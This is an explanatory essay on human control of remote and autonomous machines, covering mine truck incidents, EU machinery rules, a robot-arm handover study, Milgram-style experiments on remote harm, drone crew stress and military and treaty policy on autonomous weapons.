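*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state regulator WorkSafe WA, describes two trucks that stopped after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Two operators went to drive the trucks away manually. People at the mine believed the trucks had lost their connection, but WorkSafe WA later found that they were still connected. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost connection, and the system kept a "safety bubble" around those vehicles that prevented the trucks from moving.

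Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles one by one. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared and both trucks resumed their previous command, just as the operators were about to board. The trucks sounded two horn blasts before moving. One operator climbed into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks were in "exception" mode, which ends automatically when the obstacle is gone. The operators should have approached only if the trucks were "suspended". Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the operators did not notice the lights. Earlier network faults may have made them less wary. Whoever deactivated the last vehicle unknowingly started two trucks, while the people beside the trucks had no control over them. If those people had applied their own locks, the trucks could not have started.

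A stationary machine is therefore safe only if nothing elsewhere can restart it. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control so nobody has to board them.

A control room operator can also cause an accident by giving an order that people on the ground do not know about. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night shift on which an operator sent a driverless truck round a turning loop. The intersection was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The truck turned across the path of a water cart with a driver on board. The truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and detected the cart too late to avoid a collision.

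The cart driver, who suffered minor injuries, could see the road but did not fully know the truck's intended path, although a display in the cab could show it. The control room operator had chosen the path. Neither had enough information to prevent the crash without the other.

Keeping people away reduces the harm when trucks fail. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, an unloaded driverless truck lost its grip on a wet road and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Mining Technology reports that no workers were present and nobody was hurt.

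### Controls that stop the machine when the signal disappears

Engineers design a wireless stop button to keep sending a short message that means "carry on", because relying only on a "stop" message, which might never arrive, would be dangerous. The machine stops itself if the "carry on" messages cease. The European Union regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically when it detects no such validation signal within a specified time, but leaves the length of that time to the designer.

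A short wait stops the machine sooner but causes more needless stops. If a control sends *r* messages a second, the link loses a fraction *p* of them at random, and the machine stops after *n* losses in a row, then

needless stops per hour = 3,600 × *r* × (1 − *p*) × *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

With 20 messages a second and one in ten lost, a machine that stops after five missing messages in a row would stop needlessly about every hour and a half. If it stopped after ten, needless stops would occur about once in 18 years of continuous use. The longer wait adds a quarter of a second, during which a machine moving at one metre a second travels 25 centimetres. Real losses come in clusters, for instance when a lorry blocks the signal, so needless stops would be more common than the formula predicts.

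If the link breaks, the machine can stop without a command from the operator. Stopping takes only the waiting time plus the braking time.

The same rule would let an enemy defeat an attack drone with a jammer, which is why terminal guidance does the opposite.

### What a remote supervisor may do

The new EU regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. A supervisor monitors it remotely and intermittently, with much less control than a worker with a pendant. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The regulation allows even these commands only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are operating.

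The machine must keep performing its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. Depending on the risk, it must work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, and it may not operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

The regulation requires information that gives the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and movement. Such a view is hard to achieve through cameras, but this difficulty matters less than it would for a drone pilot, because the supervisor does not have to steer and the machine must detect people by itself.

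These limits might not have prevented the near miss with the two mine trucks, even if EU law had applied in Australia. The trucks restarted automatically, and the regulation allows automatic restarts if they do not create a hazard. The requirement to detect people would have helped more, since WorkSafe WA found that the trucks did not detect a person about to board.

Further rules will cover AI that performs safety functions in machines, such as a vision system that detects people. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an EU amendment in July 2026 moved these requirements from the AI Act to machinery law. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them, but the regulation itself still applies from January 2027.

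### Letting software choose who is in control

A robot arm that stops whenever it loses its signal can waste its remote operator's time. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) tested software that switches control of a robot arm between a remote human and a local policy. The policy is a program on the robot that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

The switching software measures the link's delay, how much that delay varies and how many commands go missing. It also tracks the arm's joint positions and who has control. An image model checks the camera picture 1.5 times a second for signs that the task is progressing, the arm has stalled, the gripper is engaging with the target or something has gone wrong.

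A small neural network, trained on recordings of experts switching control back and forth, turns the recent readings into a score from 0 to 1. When the score reaches 0.40, control switches from one of the two to the other. Another switch can happen only after the score has dropped below 0.30 and about two-thirds of a second has passed on the real arm. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching.

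The arm had to put oranges on a plate in a simulation and yellow ducks on a plate in the laboratory. The researchers changed the link's quality every eight seconds on a schedule. Conditions ranged from a round-trip latency of 50 milliseconds with no losses to a latency of 500 milliseconds with no commands getting through. The researchers tested each method ten times in each setting.

| | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Average time when successful, simulation | Average time when successful, real arm |
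|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote human only | 90% | 100% | 15.3 s | 28.3 s |
| Local policy only | 60% | 50% | 33.4 s | 59.5 s |
| TEAR | 90% | 90% | 45.2 s | 63.7 s |

With TEAR, the human controlled the arm for an average of 19.8 percent of the steps in simulation and 27.4 percent on the real arm. Ten attempts are too few to compare success rates precisely. On the real arm, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 60 to 98 percent for TEAR and 24 to 76 percent for the local policy.

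The remote human did at least as well as TEAR and finished in less than half the time, even though the link sometimes failed completely. When commands stopped arriving, the real arm held its position until they resumed. For this task, waiting for the human worked better than continuing without one. But TEAR needed less human control, which could be valuable if outages lasted several minutes or one person had to look after many arms.

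Human work fell by less than the percentages given, because someone supervised the real trials throughout. The software switched control 18 times, and people switched it manually four times in two of the ten attempts.

The network also missed five of the seven expert switches when Zhang and colleagues tested it on ten simulated recordings, and it raised four false alarms. A simple rule missed four switches but raised 25 false alarms.

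Like factory rules, TEAR lets only one source control the robot at a time, but software chooses the source, whereas a factory worker chooses it with a key. The same score triggers a switch in either direction, so the system could hand control to a human whose link is dead. In the tests, where the gripper held a duck, that would only cause a pause. The tests degraded the commands but not the video, so they do not show how well a human would take over when both are poor.

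### Where stopping is not enough

Unlike aircraft, most factory robots can stop safely, and their networks fail mainly because of faults and interference rather than enemy jamming. Sabotage is still possible, and the European Union regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. But the regulation excludes weapons and machinery designed for military use, and ISO (2025) excludes military and airborne robots from its standard for industrial robots. Both sets of rules work well partly because designers can usually assume that stopping is the right response to uncertainty.

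A moving machine may be unable to stop in time. The truck that slid at Jimblebar would have kept sliding whatever command it received, so the supervisor would have had to slow it before the road became slippery.

Stopping can also be the wrong response when a robot has trapped someone, because the arm may keep pressing on them. The European Union regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger a protective movement where necessary, and requires manufacturers to explain how to rescue people. Someone beside the robot can see which way the arm must move and hear whether the movement is hurting the trapped person more. Rescuers may have to release the brakes by hand, and the arm can then fall under its own weight. Rescue also depends on somebody noticing the accident. In 1979, in the first recorded US robot death, a robot's arm struck a man at a car plant. The robot went on working, and nobody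 found him for 30 minutes.

A crane that stops with a load in the air leaves it hanging over whatever is below. The regulation requires that the load not fall unexpectedly or sink dangerously, even if the power fails or the operator stops operating the crane. Someone still has to decide where to put the load down, so the regulation also requires an operating position with the widest possible view of the load's path.

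## Whether distance changes the willingness to use force

Unlike a worker who can be crushed by a robot they misjudge, a Reaper crew in Nevada is in no danger if it misjudges a target. Critics of remote weapons suspect that this makes killing too easy. Their suspicion combines the claim that distance weakens restraint, making people readier to harm others, with the claim that it weakens responsibility, so that people feel, or actually are, less answerable for the harm. Either claim could be true without the other, since a pilot might fire more readily from far away and still accept all the blame.

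### Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence on restraint comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. He told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning. Each acted as a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a teacher hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue.

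Milgram varied the arrangement of his experiment, with 40 teachers in each version below. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) used his original data sheets to confirm how many teachers gave the maximum shock.

| Learner | Experimenter | Teachers who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| In the next room, no cries | Present | 26 (65%) |
| In the next room, cries audible | Present | 25 (62.5%) |
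| In the same room | Present | 16 (40%) |
| Teacher holds his hand on the shock plate | Present | 12 (30%) |
| In the next room, cries audible | Absent, reachable by telephone | 9 (22.5%) |
| In the next room, cries audible | Absent, leaves recorded orders | 15 (37.5%) |
| In the next room, someone else gives the shocks | Present | 37 (92.5%) |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, teachers obeyed less when the learner was in the room. Hearing his cries through the wall made almost no difference, perhaps because he still pounded on the wall in the version without cries. In a pilot study where he made no sound, every teacher reached 450 volts, according to Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*.

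In Milgram's experiments, participants were more obedient when they were farther from the victim, but less obedient when they were farther from the experimenter. Fewer than a quarter went to the maximum shock when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, and Milgram noticed that several secretly gave weaker shocks than ordered. When participants could choose the shock level, only one in 40 went to the maximum. A remote weapon crew is far from its target but may have a superior in the room or watching the same video, while a soldier on patrol may be close to the people at risk and out of the commander's sight. Both the distance from the target and the closer supervision would make the remote crew more obedient, though a crew can also obey an order to hold fire.

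Each version was small, so the numbers are imprecise. The fall from 25 teachers to 16 when the learner moved into the room has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 44 percentage points. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions with 740 teachers and found that closeness to the learner still reduced obedience after they allowed for other differences. The experimenter's absence cut the odds of full obedience to about a third.

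Pooling the data does not correct other flaws in the experiments. The experimenter often departed from his script when he urged teachers to continue, and some teachers doubted that the shocks were real. A teacher could more easily doubt a man's pain when the man was in another room than when the teacher was holding his hand, so disbelief may explain part of the apparent effect of distance.

In a study published in 2009, the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which participants could hear the learner's cries. He stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70 percent were ready to continue. He did not vary the distance between participant and learner. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) came closer to testing the effect of distance. It used a computer-generated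 learner, and all 34 participants knew she was not real. The 11 who communicated with her by text gave every shock, while six of the 23 who saw and heard her gave fewer. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Even a reliable result would be hard to apply to weapon crews. Milgram's volunteers believed they were hurting an innocent stranger who wanted to stop. Crews have training and rules, usually believe the target is an enemy, and may think a missile will save somebody's life. They also divide the work. The analyst who identifies a target does not fire, much as the teacher in one version of the experiment only read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks. These differences could make distance matter more or less than it did for Milgram's volunteers.

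### Newer experiments on remote harm

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues asked people to kill ladybirds with a machine that, unknown to them, was fake. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that people in the same room as the insects tried to kill fewer than people who operated the machine remotely. Whether the remote group believed the machine was in another room or another state made no significant difference. If this carried over to weapons, distance would affect a drone pilot in a cellar two kilometres from the target about as much as a crew in Nevada.

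Image quality may matter too. In experiments described in Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online*, people divided money more selfishly when they saw their partner's face only as a blur, even on a live video call. Drone video often shows people as blurs, but findings about dividing money may not apply to decisions to kill.

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) let participants earn a little money by ordering a real, mildly painful shock. Either a person or a simple robot delivered it while the participant watched the victim's hand on video. In the first study, with 38 participants, the number of shocks ordered did not differ significantly between the person and the robot. Some brain regions linked to empathy responded less to the victim's pain in these participants than in an earlier group who had pressed the button themselves, but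 the number of shocks did not differ significantly between the two groups.

*Only giving orders?*, an earlier study of the same kind, found that 31 women gave a shock in about 36 of 60 rounds when they pressed the button themselves and 31 of 60 when they ordered someone else to press it. In the study's first experiment, participants gave more shocks when they gave the orders. These results give little reason to think that an intermediary, human or robot, reliably makes people harsher.

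People may also experience distance differently. *From Canada to Japan* (2025) compared operating a robot nearby with operating one 10,000 kilometres away. One participant found the nearby robot, unlike the distant one, "nothing like a video game", while another felt awe at controlling a real machine so far away. The task involved no harm, so the study provides little evidence about restraint in using force.

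### Watching someone for days

A drone crew can closely observe a person on the other side of the world. The epidemiologist Jean Lin Otto (quoted in Kelly, *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*) explained that drone pilots may stare at the same ground for days and then "witness the carnage", while pilots of crewed aircraft leave as soon as they can. Over five eight-hour shifts, a drone crew could watch a man repair his roof and play with his children. A fighter pilot who bombs the man's house from six kilometres up is physically far closer but may never see him.

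*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that displays combining several sensors can increase an operator's sense of intimacy with the people under observation. This might make operators more restrained. In Milgram's experiments, only 3 of 20 teachers reached 450 volts when the learner was a friend or relative. But a crew's acquaintance with its target is one-sided, and the crew is looking for signs of guilt. Before the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, hours of watching made people more confident in a mistaken judgment.

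### Stress and trauma among drone crews

If remote killing felt like a game, it should rarely trouble the people who do it. Researchers have used medical records and questionnaires to compare drone crews with other groups, mostly looking for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) covers enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of Israeli operators. The first three rows of the table below come from US Air Force medical records for 2003 to 2019, with rates adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments.

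| Group | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,687 US Air Force drone pilots | Airmen in other jobs | New mental or behavioural health diagnoses | 56% lower rate |
| 13,384 US Air Force pilots of crewed aircraft | Airmen in other jobs | New mental or behavioural health diagnoses | 69% lower rate |
| 6,793 other US Air Force drone crew | Airmen in other jobs | New PTSD diagnoses | 32% higher rate |
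| 1,084 US Air Force drone operators | Published rates for other military personnel | Symptom questionnaire | 4.3% met PTSD criteria, against 10–18% |
| 2,856 US Army drone operators | 675,692 other enlisted soldiers | PTSD diagnoses | 3.26%, against 6.87% |
| 41 Israeli drone operators | No outside group | Questionnaires | Average depression and anxiety below clinical thresholds |

Drone pilots received diagnoses at about 1.4 times the rate of crewed-aircraft pilots, their closest comparison group. Both kinds of pilot may hide symptoms, because a diagnosis can stop them flying. In the Army, drone operators' risk of a PTSD diagnosis was still 34 percent lower than other soldiers' after Nelson and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age, recent combat and screening results. Many of the other soldiers had faced physical danger that the operators had not.

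The Israeli study relied on a small group of volunteers. Volunteers with more than three years in the job had twice the average depression score of newer operators, but both averages were in the normal range. Gal and colleagues suggest that the difference could reflect burnout over a long career rather than the effect of seeing combat.

PTSD diagnoses may also miss moral injury, the distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, argue that drone crews suffer more from guilt than from fear, especially if they carry out strikes. Their review calls for some caution because it gives a PTSD rate of 8.2 percent for the same Army operators for whom Nelson and colleagues report 3.26 percent. SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* reports that the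 US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders a study of moral injury, PTSD and burnout in drone crews.

These studies are good evidence that remote killing distresses some operators, but distress is a poor measure of restraint, because a crew could fire too readily and still feel guilty for years.

### Why a safe operator might wait

Distance could also make people more restrained. A soldier who thinks a stranger is reaching for a grenade may die if he waits to make sure, and fear encourages a hasty shot. A drone operator who waits in the same situation may lose only the drone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes a related argument in just-war theory, that armed forces have a duty to use remote systems partly because these shield operators from trauma and moral failure. The paper questions whether distance gives such protection.

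Suppose a crew believes there is a probability *p* that a person is about to attack. Let *L* be the harm if an attacker strikes while the crew waits, and *K* the harm of killing an innocent person. Waiting causes less expected harm than firing when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*K*, or

*p* < *K* / (*K* + *L*)

If an attack would kill one person, *K* and *L* are equal, and the crew should wait unless it is more than 50 percent sure. This threshold rises to 95 percent if the attack would destroy only a drone and the crew considers that a twentieth as bad as a death.

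The advantage shrinks when friendly troops are near the target, because *L* then involves lives again. It could also shrink if commanders order more attacks because they know no crew will die. Individual operators might then be more patient while the armed force as a whole kills more people.

### How to separate the two effects

Moving an operator away from a target removes both the danger to the operator and the victim's presence, so simply comparing remote and onboard crews cannot show which of the two changed their behaviour. An experiment would have to vary them separately. Trained crews could judge the same simulated encounters under the same rules and time limits. Half the crews would receive a mild electric shock whenever an attacker got through. Within each half, some crews would see the people in detail and others would see them only as small shapes.

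Researchers would also need to distinguish willingness to fire from the ability to recognise an attacker, since a blurred picture affects both. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, does this with two measures:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of attackers that a crew fires at, *F* is the share of innocent people it fires at, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. *d*′ measures how well the crew tells the two groups apart, and *c* measures how reluctant it is to fire.

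A crew that fires at 90 percent of attackers and 20 percent of innocent people has a *d*′ of 2.12 and a *c* of −0.22. One that fires at 80 percent and 10 percent has the same *d*′ but a *c* of +0.22, so it distinguishes attackers from innocent people equally well but is less willing to fire. Danger and showing people as shapes could both lower *c*. The first effect would support the argument about fear, and the second would support the claim that distance from the victim weakens restraint.

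Researchers could use combat records to test whether the results hold outside the laboratory, but only if the records included occasions when a crew could have fired and did not, which strike totals omit.

### The medal for fighting from a distance

On 13 February 2013 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators, cyber personnel and others who affected combat from elsewhere. Its purpose was to reward "extraordinary achievement, not involving acts of valor" (Nextgov, 2013). *Hagel eliminates 'Distinguished Warfare Medal'* (Garamone, 2013) reports that the medal would rank just above the Bronze Star, and that critics objected because this also put it above the Purple Heart, which goes to those wounded or killed in action.

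Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, at first defended the medal. In a letter quoted in IDGA's *Hagel Gets Rid of the Hated New Drone Medal*, he explained that its criteria deliberately set no geographic limit. He then ordered a review and cancelled the medal on 15 April. His memorandum, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Distinguished Warfare Medal Eliminated*, reserved existing combat medals for people who face "the physical risk and hardship of combat", perform valorous acts, or are wounded or killed in combat. The VFW, a veterans' organisation with two million members, welcomed the decision because medals earned only in combat would keep their high rank.

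The replacement was a small bronze letter "R", for remote, that attaches to existing, mostly non-combat medals. The Pentagon introduced it in 2017, and the Air Force presented its first ones to Reaper crews at Creech the following year. The Air Force has since added a separate campaign medal for remote combat. Its criteria, listed in the Air Force Personnel Center's *Remote Combat Effects Campaign Medal*, require that recipients had a "direct and immediate impact" on an operation and were not at risk from hostile action.

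The Pentagon gave remote crews less honour because they were not in danger, while accepting that they directly caused the results. Courage depends on the risk a person takes, so the crews' safety is a reason to give them less honour, but it does not reduce their blame for killing a bystander.

### Whether blame follows location or power

Experiments suggest that people's sense of responsibility depends heavily on whether they had a choice. In Caspar and colleagues' first study, participants rated their responsibility at 82 percent when they chose to send an order to a robot and 81 percent when they chose to send it to a person. The rating fell to 56 percent when they only relayed the experimenter's order, although they were no further from the victim.

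In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software offered them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. After a crash on the last flight, those with one option felt less responsible than the others. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference.

On that last flight, however, every action led to a crash. Participants with several options felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. Nominal control may therefore be enough to make an operator accept blame, which could help an organisation looking for a scapegoat. Faas and colleagues warn against offering such "pseudo-choices" and counting them as human oversight.

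Military investigators have not treated distance as an excuse. After the Uruzgan airstrike, they blamed the drone crew in Nevada as well as command posts in Afghanistan, and the Patriot board recommended a reprimand for an officer who was not at the battery that fired. That officer's location matters less than whether the officer had the knowledge and time to stop the missile.

Blame can also depend on earlier decisions. It would be unfair to blame a drone pilot for failing to abort after jamming cut the link, but the pilot could fairly be blamed for locking on above a crowded road knowing that the link would probably fail. By the same standard, the officers who decided how the Patriot crews were trained and made automatic mode the default may deserve more blame than the crews.

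## What military doctrine and treaty talks require

Blaming the people who set up a weapon is fairer if they knew beforehand what the rules required. A rule on human control could specify where the human must be, what link they must have to the weapon, and what the weapon must do if that link fails. None of the main military policies specifies the human's location, and few deal clearly with a failed link.

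### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The United States has the most detailed public policy, Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), then replaced that version with *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that this wording did not change. He led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he knows it well but has some stake in its reputation. The wording allows people to exercise that judgment from anywhere, and as early as the planning stage.

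Both versions of the directive define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The 2023 version adds that a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if it uses terminal guidance to reach a lorry its pilot chose, even after the link fails, while a drone that searches an area for any tank is autonomous.

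Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In 2012 the main exemption was for human-supervised weapons that defended "manned" bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or massed attacks and did not select people as targets. Scharre reads this as a requirement to keep the weapon where people could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. But the wording only required people to be present at the defended site and someone to supervise the weapon, possibly from elsewhere. It did not require the people on site to be able to shut the weapon down.

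The 2023 directive extended the exemption to networked defence of a base "where the autonomous weapon system is not co-located with the installation". It also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so both the weapon and the vehicle or vessel it defends may now have nobody aboard. The Pentagon allowed these arrangements before 2023, but only with senior approval.

Under the 2012 directive, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 directive has no separate rule saying this. Scharre's commentary does not mention the deletion, but it covers only the changes he considered most significant.

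The definitions preserve part of the old ban's effect. A drone designed to pick its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and normally needs senior review. Even under the old ban, senior officials could approve exceptions. The deletion therefore changed less than it appears to, but it removed a plain instruction to engineers about what a jammed drone must not do.

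| Situation | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| A jammed drone continues to the lorry its pilot chose | No senior review | No senior review |
| A jammed drone is designed to look for another target | Senior review | Senior review |
| A supervised gun defends the crewed ship it is on from missiles | No senior review | No senior review |
| A supervised launcher elsewhere on the network defends a base from missiles | Senior review | No senior review |
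| A supervised gun defends an uncrewed vessel from missiles | Senior review | No senior review |

The 2023 directive has a more general rule for weapons that cannot keep to their limits. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions, or else "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". The area limit is new. A jammed weapon cannot obtain input, so it must stop once it is outside those limits. But a weapon that loses its link while still within the limits may continue its attack.

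Supervised weapons face a stricter standard. Their operators must be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails, and the directive lists jamming as a cause of failure. Together, these definitions come close to the time test. They imply that a launcher 30 kilometres from its supervisor needs a backup, such as automatically holding fire when the link fails. The directive does not state this requirement or define "unacceptable", so a reviewer might accept a second radio that the enemy can also jam.

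Even officials misdescribe this policy. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defences against drones, said in 2021 that it required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". More recently, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and it allows weapons to attack without an operator's approval.

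Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Scharre notes that a waiver used to require a request from all three approving officials, but that the 2023 wording lets any one of them request it. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarises a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days.

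### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year afterwards. As of early December, the 2023 directive still seems to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without publishing it.

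The memorandum gives some idea of the priorities for a revision. It orders faster adoption of AI and requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". It does not mention human judgement over the use of force or what a weapon should do without a communications link.

One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. This would bar a supplier from cutting off American troops as SpaceX cut off Russian Starlink users. Taken literally, it would also cover enemy jamming. The surest way to meet that part would be to build weapons that need no link, but this would make them harder for both the enemy and their own operators to stop.

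A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The revision did not yet exist, so the letter is evidence of concern in Congress rather than of the Pentagon's plans.

Others wanted the update to change the definitions. In July, Just Security argued that the directive needed tightening rather than an overhaul, because people use "autonomous weapons" for very different systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. This addresses a gap, because the weapon that strikes the targets can still count as semi-autonomous when an operator approves every target the software recommends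 after glancing at it for a few seconds.

### British, NATO and Red Cross standards

JSP 936, a 2024 British defence publication, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain's broader policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts either real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. A British commander could therefore comply with the broader policy without any link to the weapon during the attack, if the limits suited the circumstances.

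NATO adopted its principles for military AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. The Cove quotes the key words as "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply". This wording makes it easier to identify who must answer for an attack, but someone can be clearly responsible for a weapon they cannot stop. The principles also include an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. That would not obviously cover a jammed drone flying exactly as designed towards a lorry that civilians have just boarded.

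The International Committee of the Red Cross made more specific proposals in 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and the duration, area and scale of use. It also proposed allowing their use only where civilians are absent and requiring effective human supervision, so that people can intervene and deactivate the weapons in time.

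This combination partly addresses jamming, because limits on targets, time and area still apply after the link fails. The requirement for timely intervention is harder to meet without the link. The ICRC's wording does not clearly settle whether a two-minute flight over an empty field needs further supervision. The proposals concern weapons that select their own targets, so they may not cover a drone locked on to a target its pilot chose.

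### What China and Russia propose

China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Acceptable weapons stay under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. This condition is stricter than any in the American directive. Taken literally, it would exclude every weapon an enemy can cut off from its operator, and even most missiles in their last second of flight.

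The definition of unacceptable weapons is so narrow that this strictness has little effect. Such a weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to terminate once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. If all five features are required, a jammed drone would fall into neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category, and a state could avoid the ban by fitting an off switch or preventing the software from learning in the field.

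Russia has argued in working papers that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise control. It accepts that people should be able to intervene, but does not regard direct control by an operator as the only option, because a higher-level control system could also change a weapon's mode or deactivate it. That system might be software, in which case the requirement would not guarantee that any human could call off an attack.

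These diplomatic papers are weak evidence of how either country's forces behave. A government can support a strict definition in Geneva because it expects the definition never to apply to its own weapons.

### The UN talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group has spent several years on a draft, whose 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording combines judgement, which the United States emphasizes, with control, which many other states and campaigners demand. The draft listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the ways to achieve this. Like "appropriate levels" in the American directive, "context-appropriate" leaves users room to decide how much control is enough.

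In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. The statement did not set its own standard for human control, so its signatories could still disagree about whether an operator needs a working link.

Governments met again in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. According to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after delegates failed overnight to overcome Russian objections. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference instead agreed to ask countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations.

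News outlets differed over whether to call this progress. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to start developing rules after 13 years of discussion, and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) described the same outcome as a delay until 2028. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) stressed that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. All three accounts are accurate. Experts now have two years to write a text, but any one of the 128 parties can block it, and the parties have not decided whether it will be binding.

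### Three standards for human control

The phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013, covers several answers to the disputed question of when a human must be in control.

The most demanding version of human control lasts until impact. The ICRAC guidelines require an operator who has full awareness of the target area, can react to changes since the planning stage, and can rapidly abort the attack. The best argument for this is that planners cannot foresee everything a weapon will encounter.

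In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) makes a related case for human decisions in close ground combat. In 2009 he led a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He believes that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that only a person can judge what someone crouching by a road intends.

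His own example doesn't fit this argument well, because he was wrong even though he was on the scene and in command. It supports giving the human better information more strongly than it supports trusting human judgement over software. He also concedes that autonomous weapons may work in settings with little clutter, such as structured airspace, but Patriot missiles killed friendly aircrew in airspace that commanders were supposed to be controlling.

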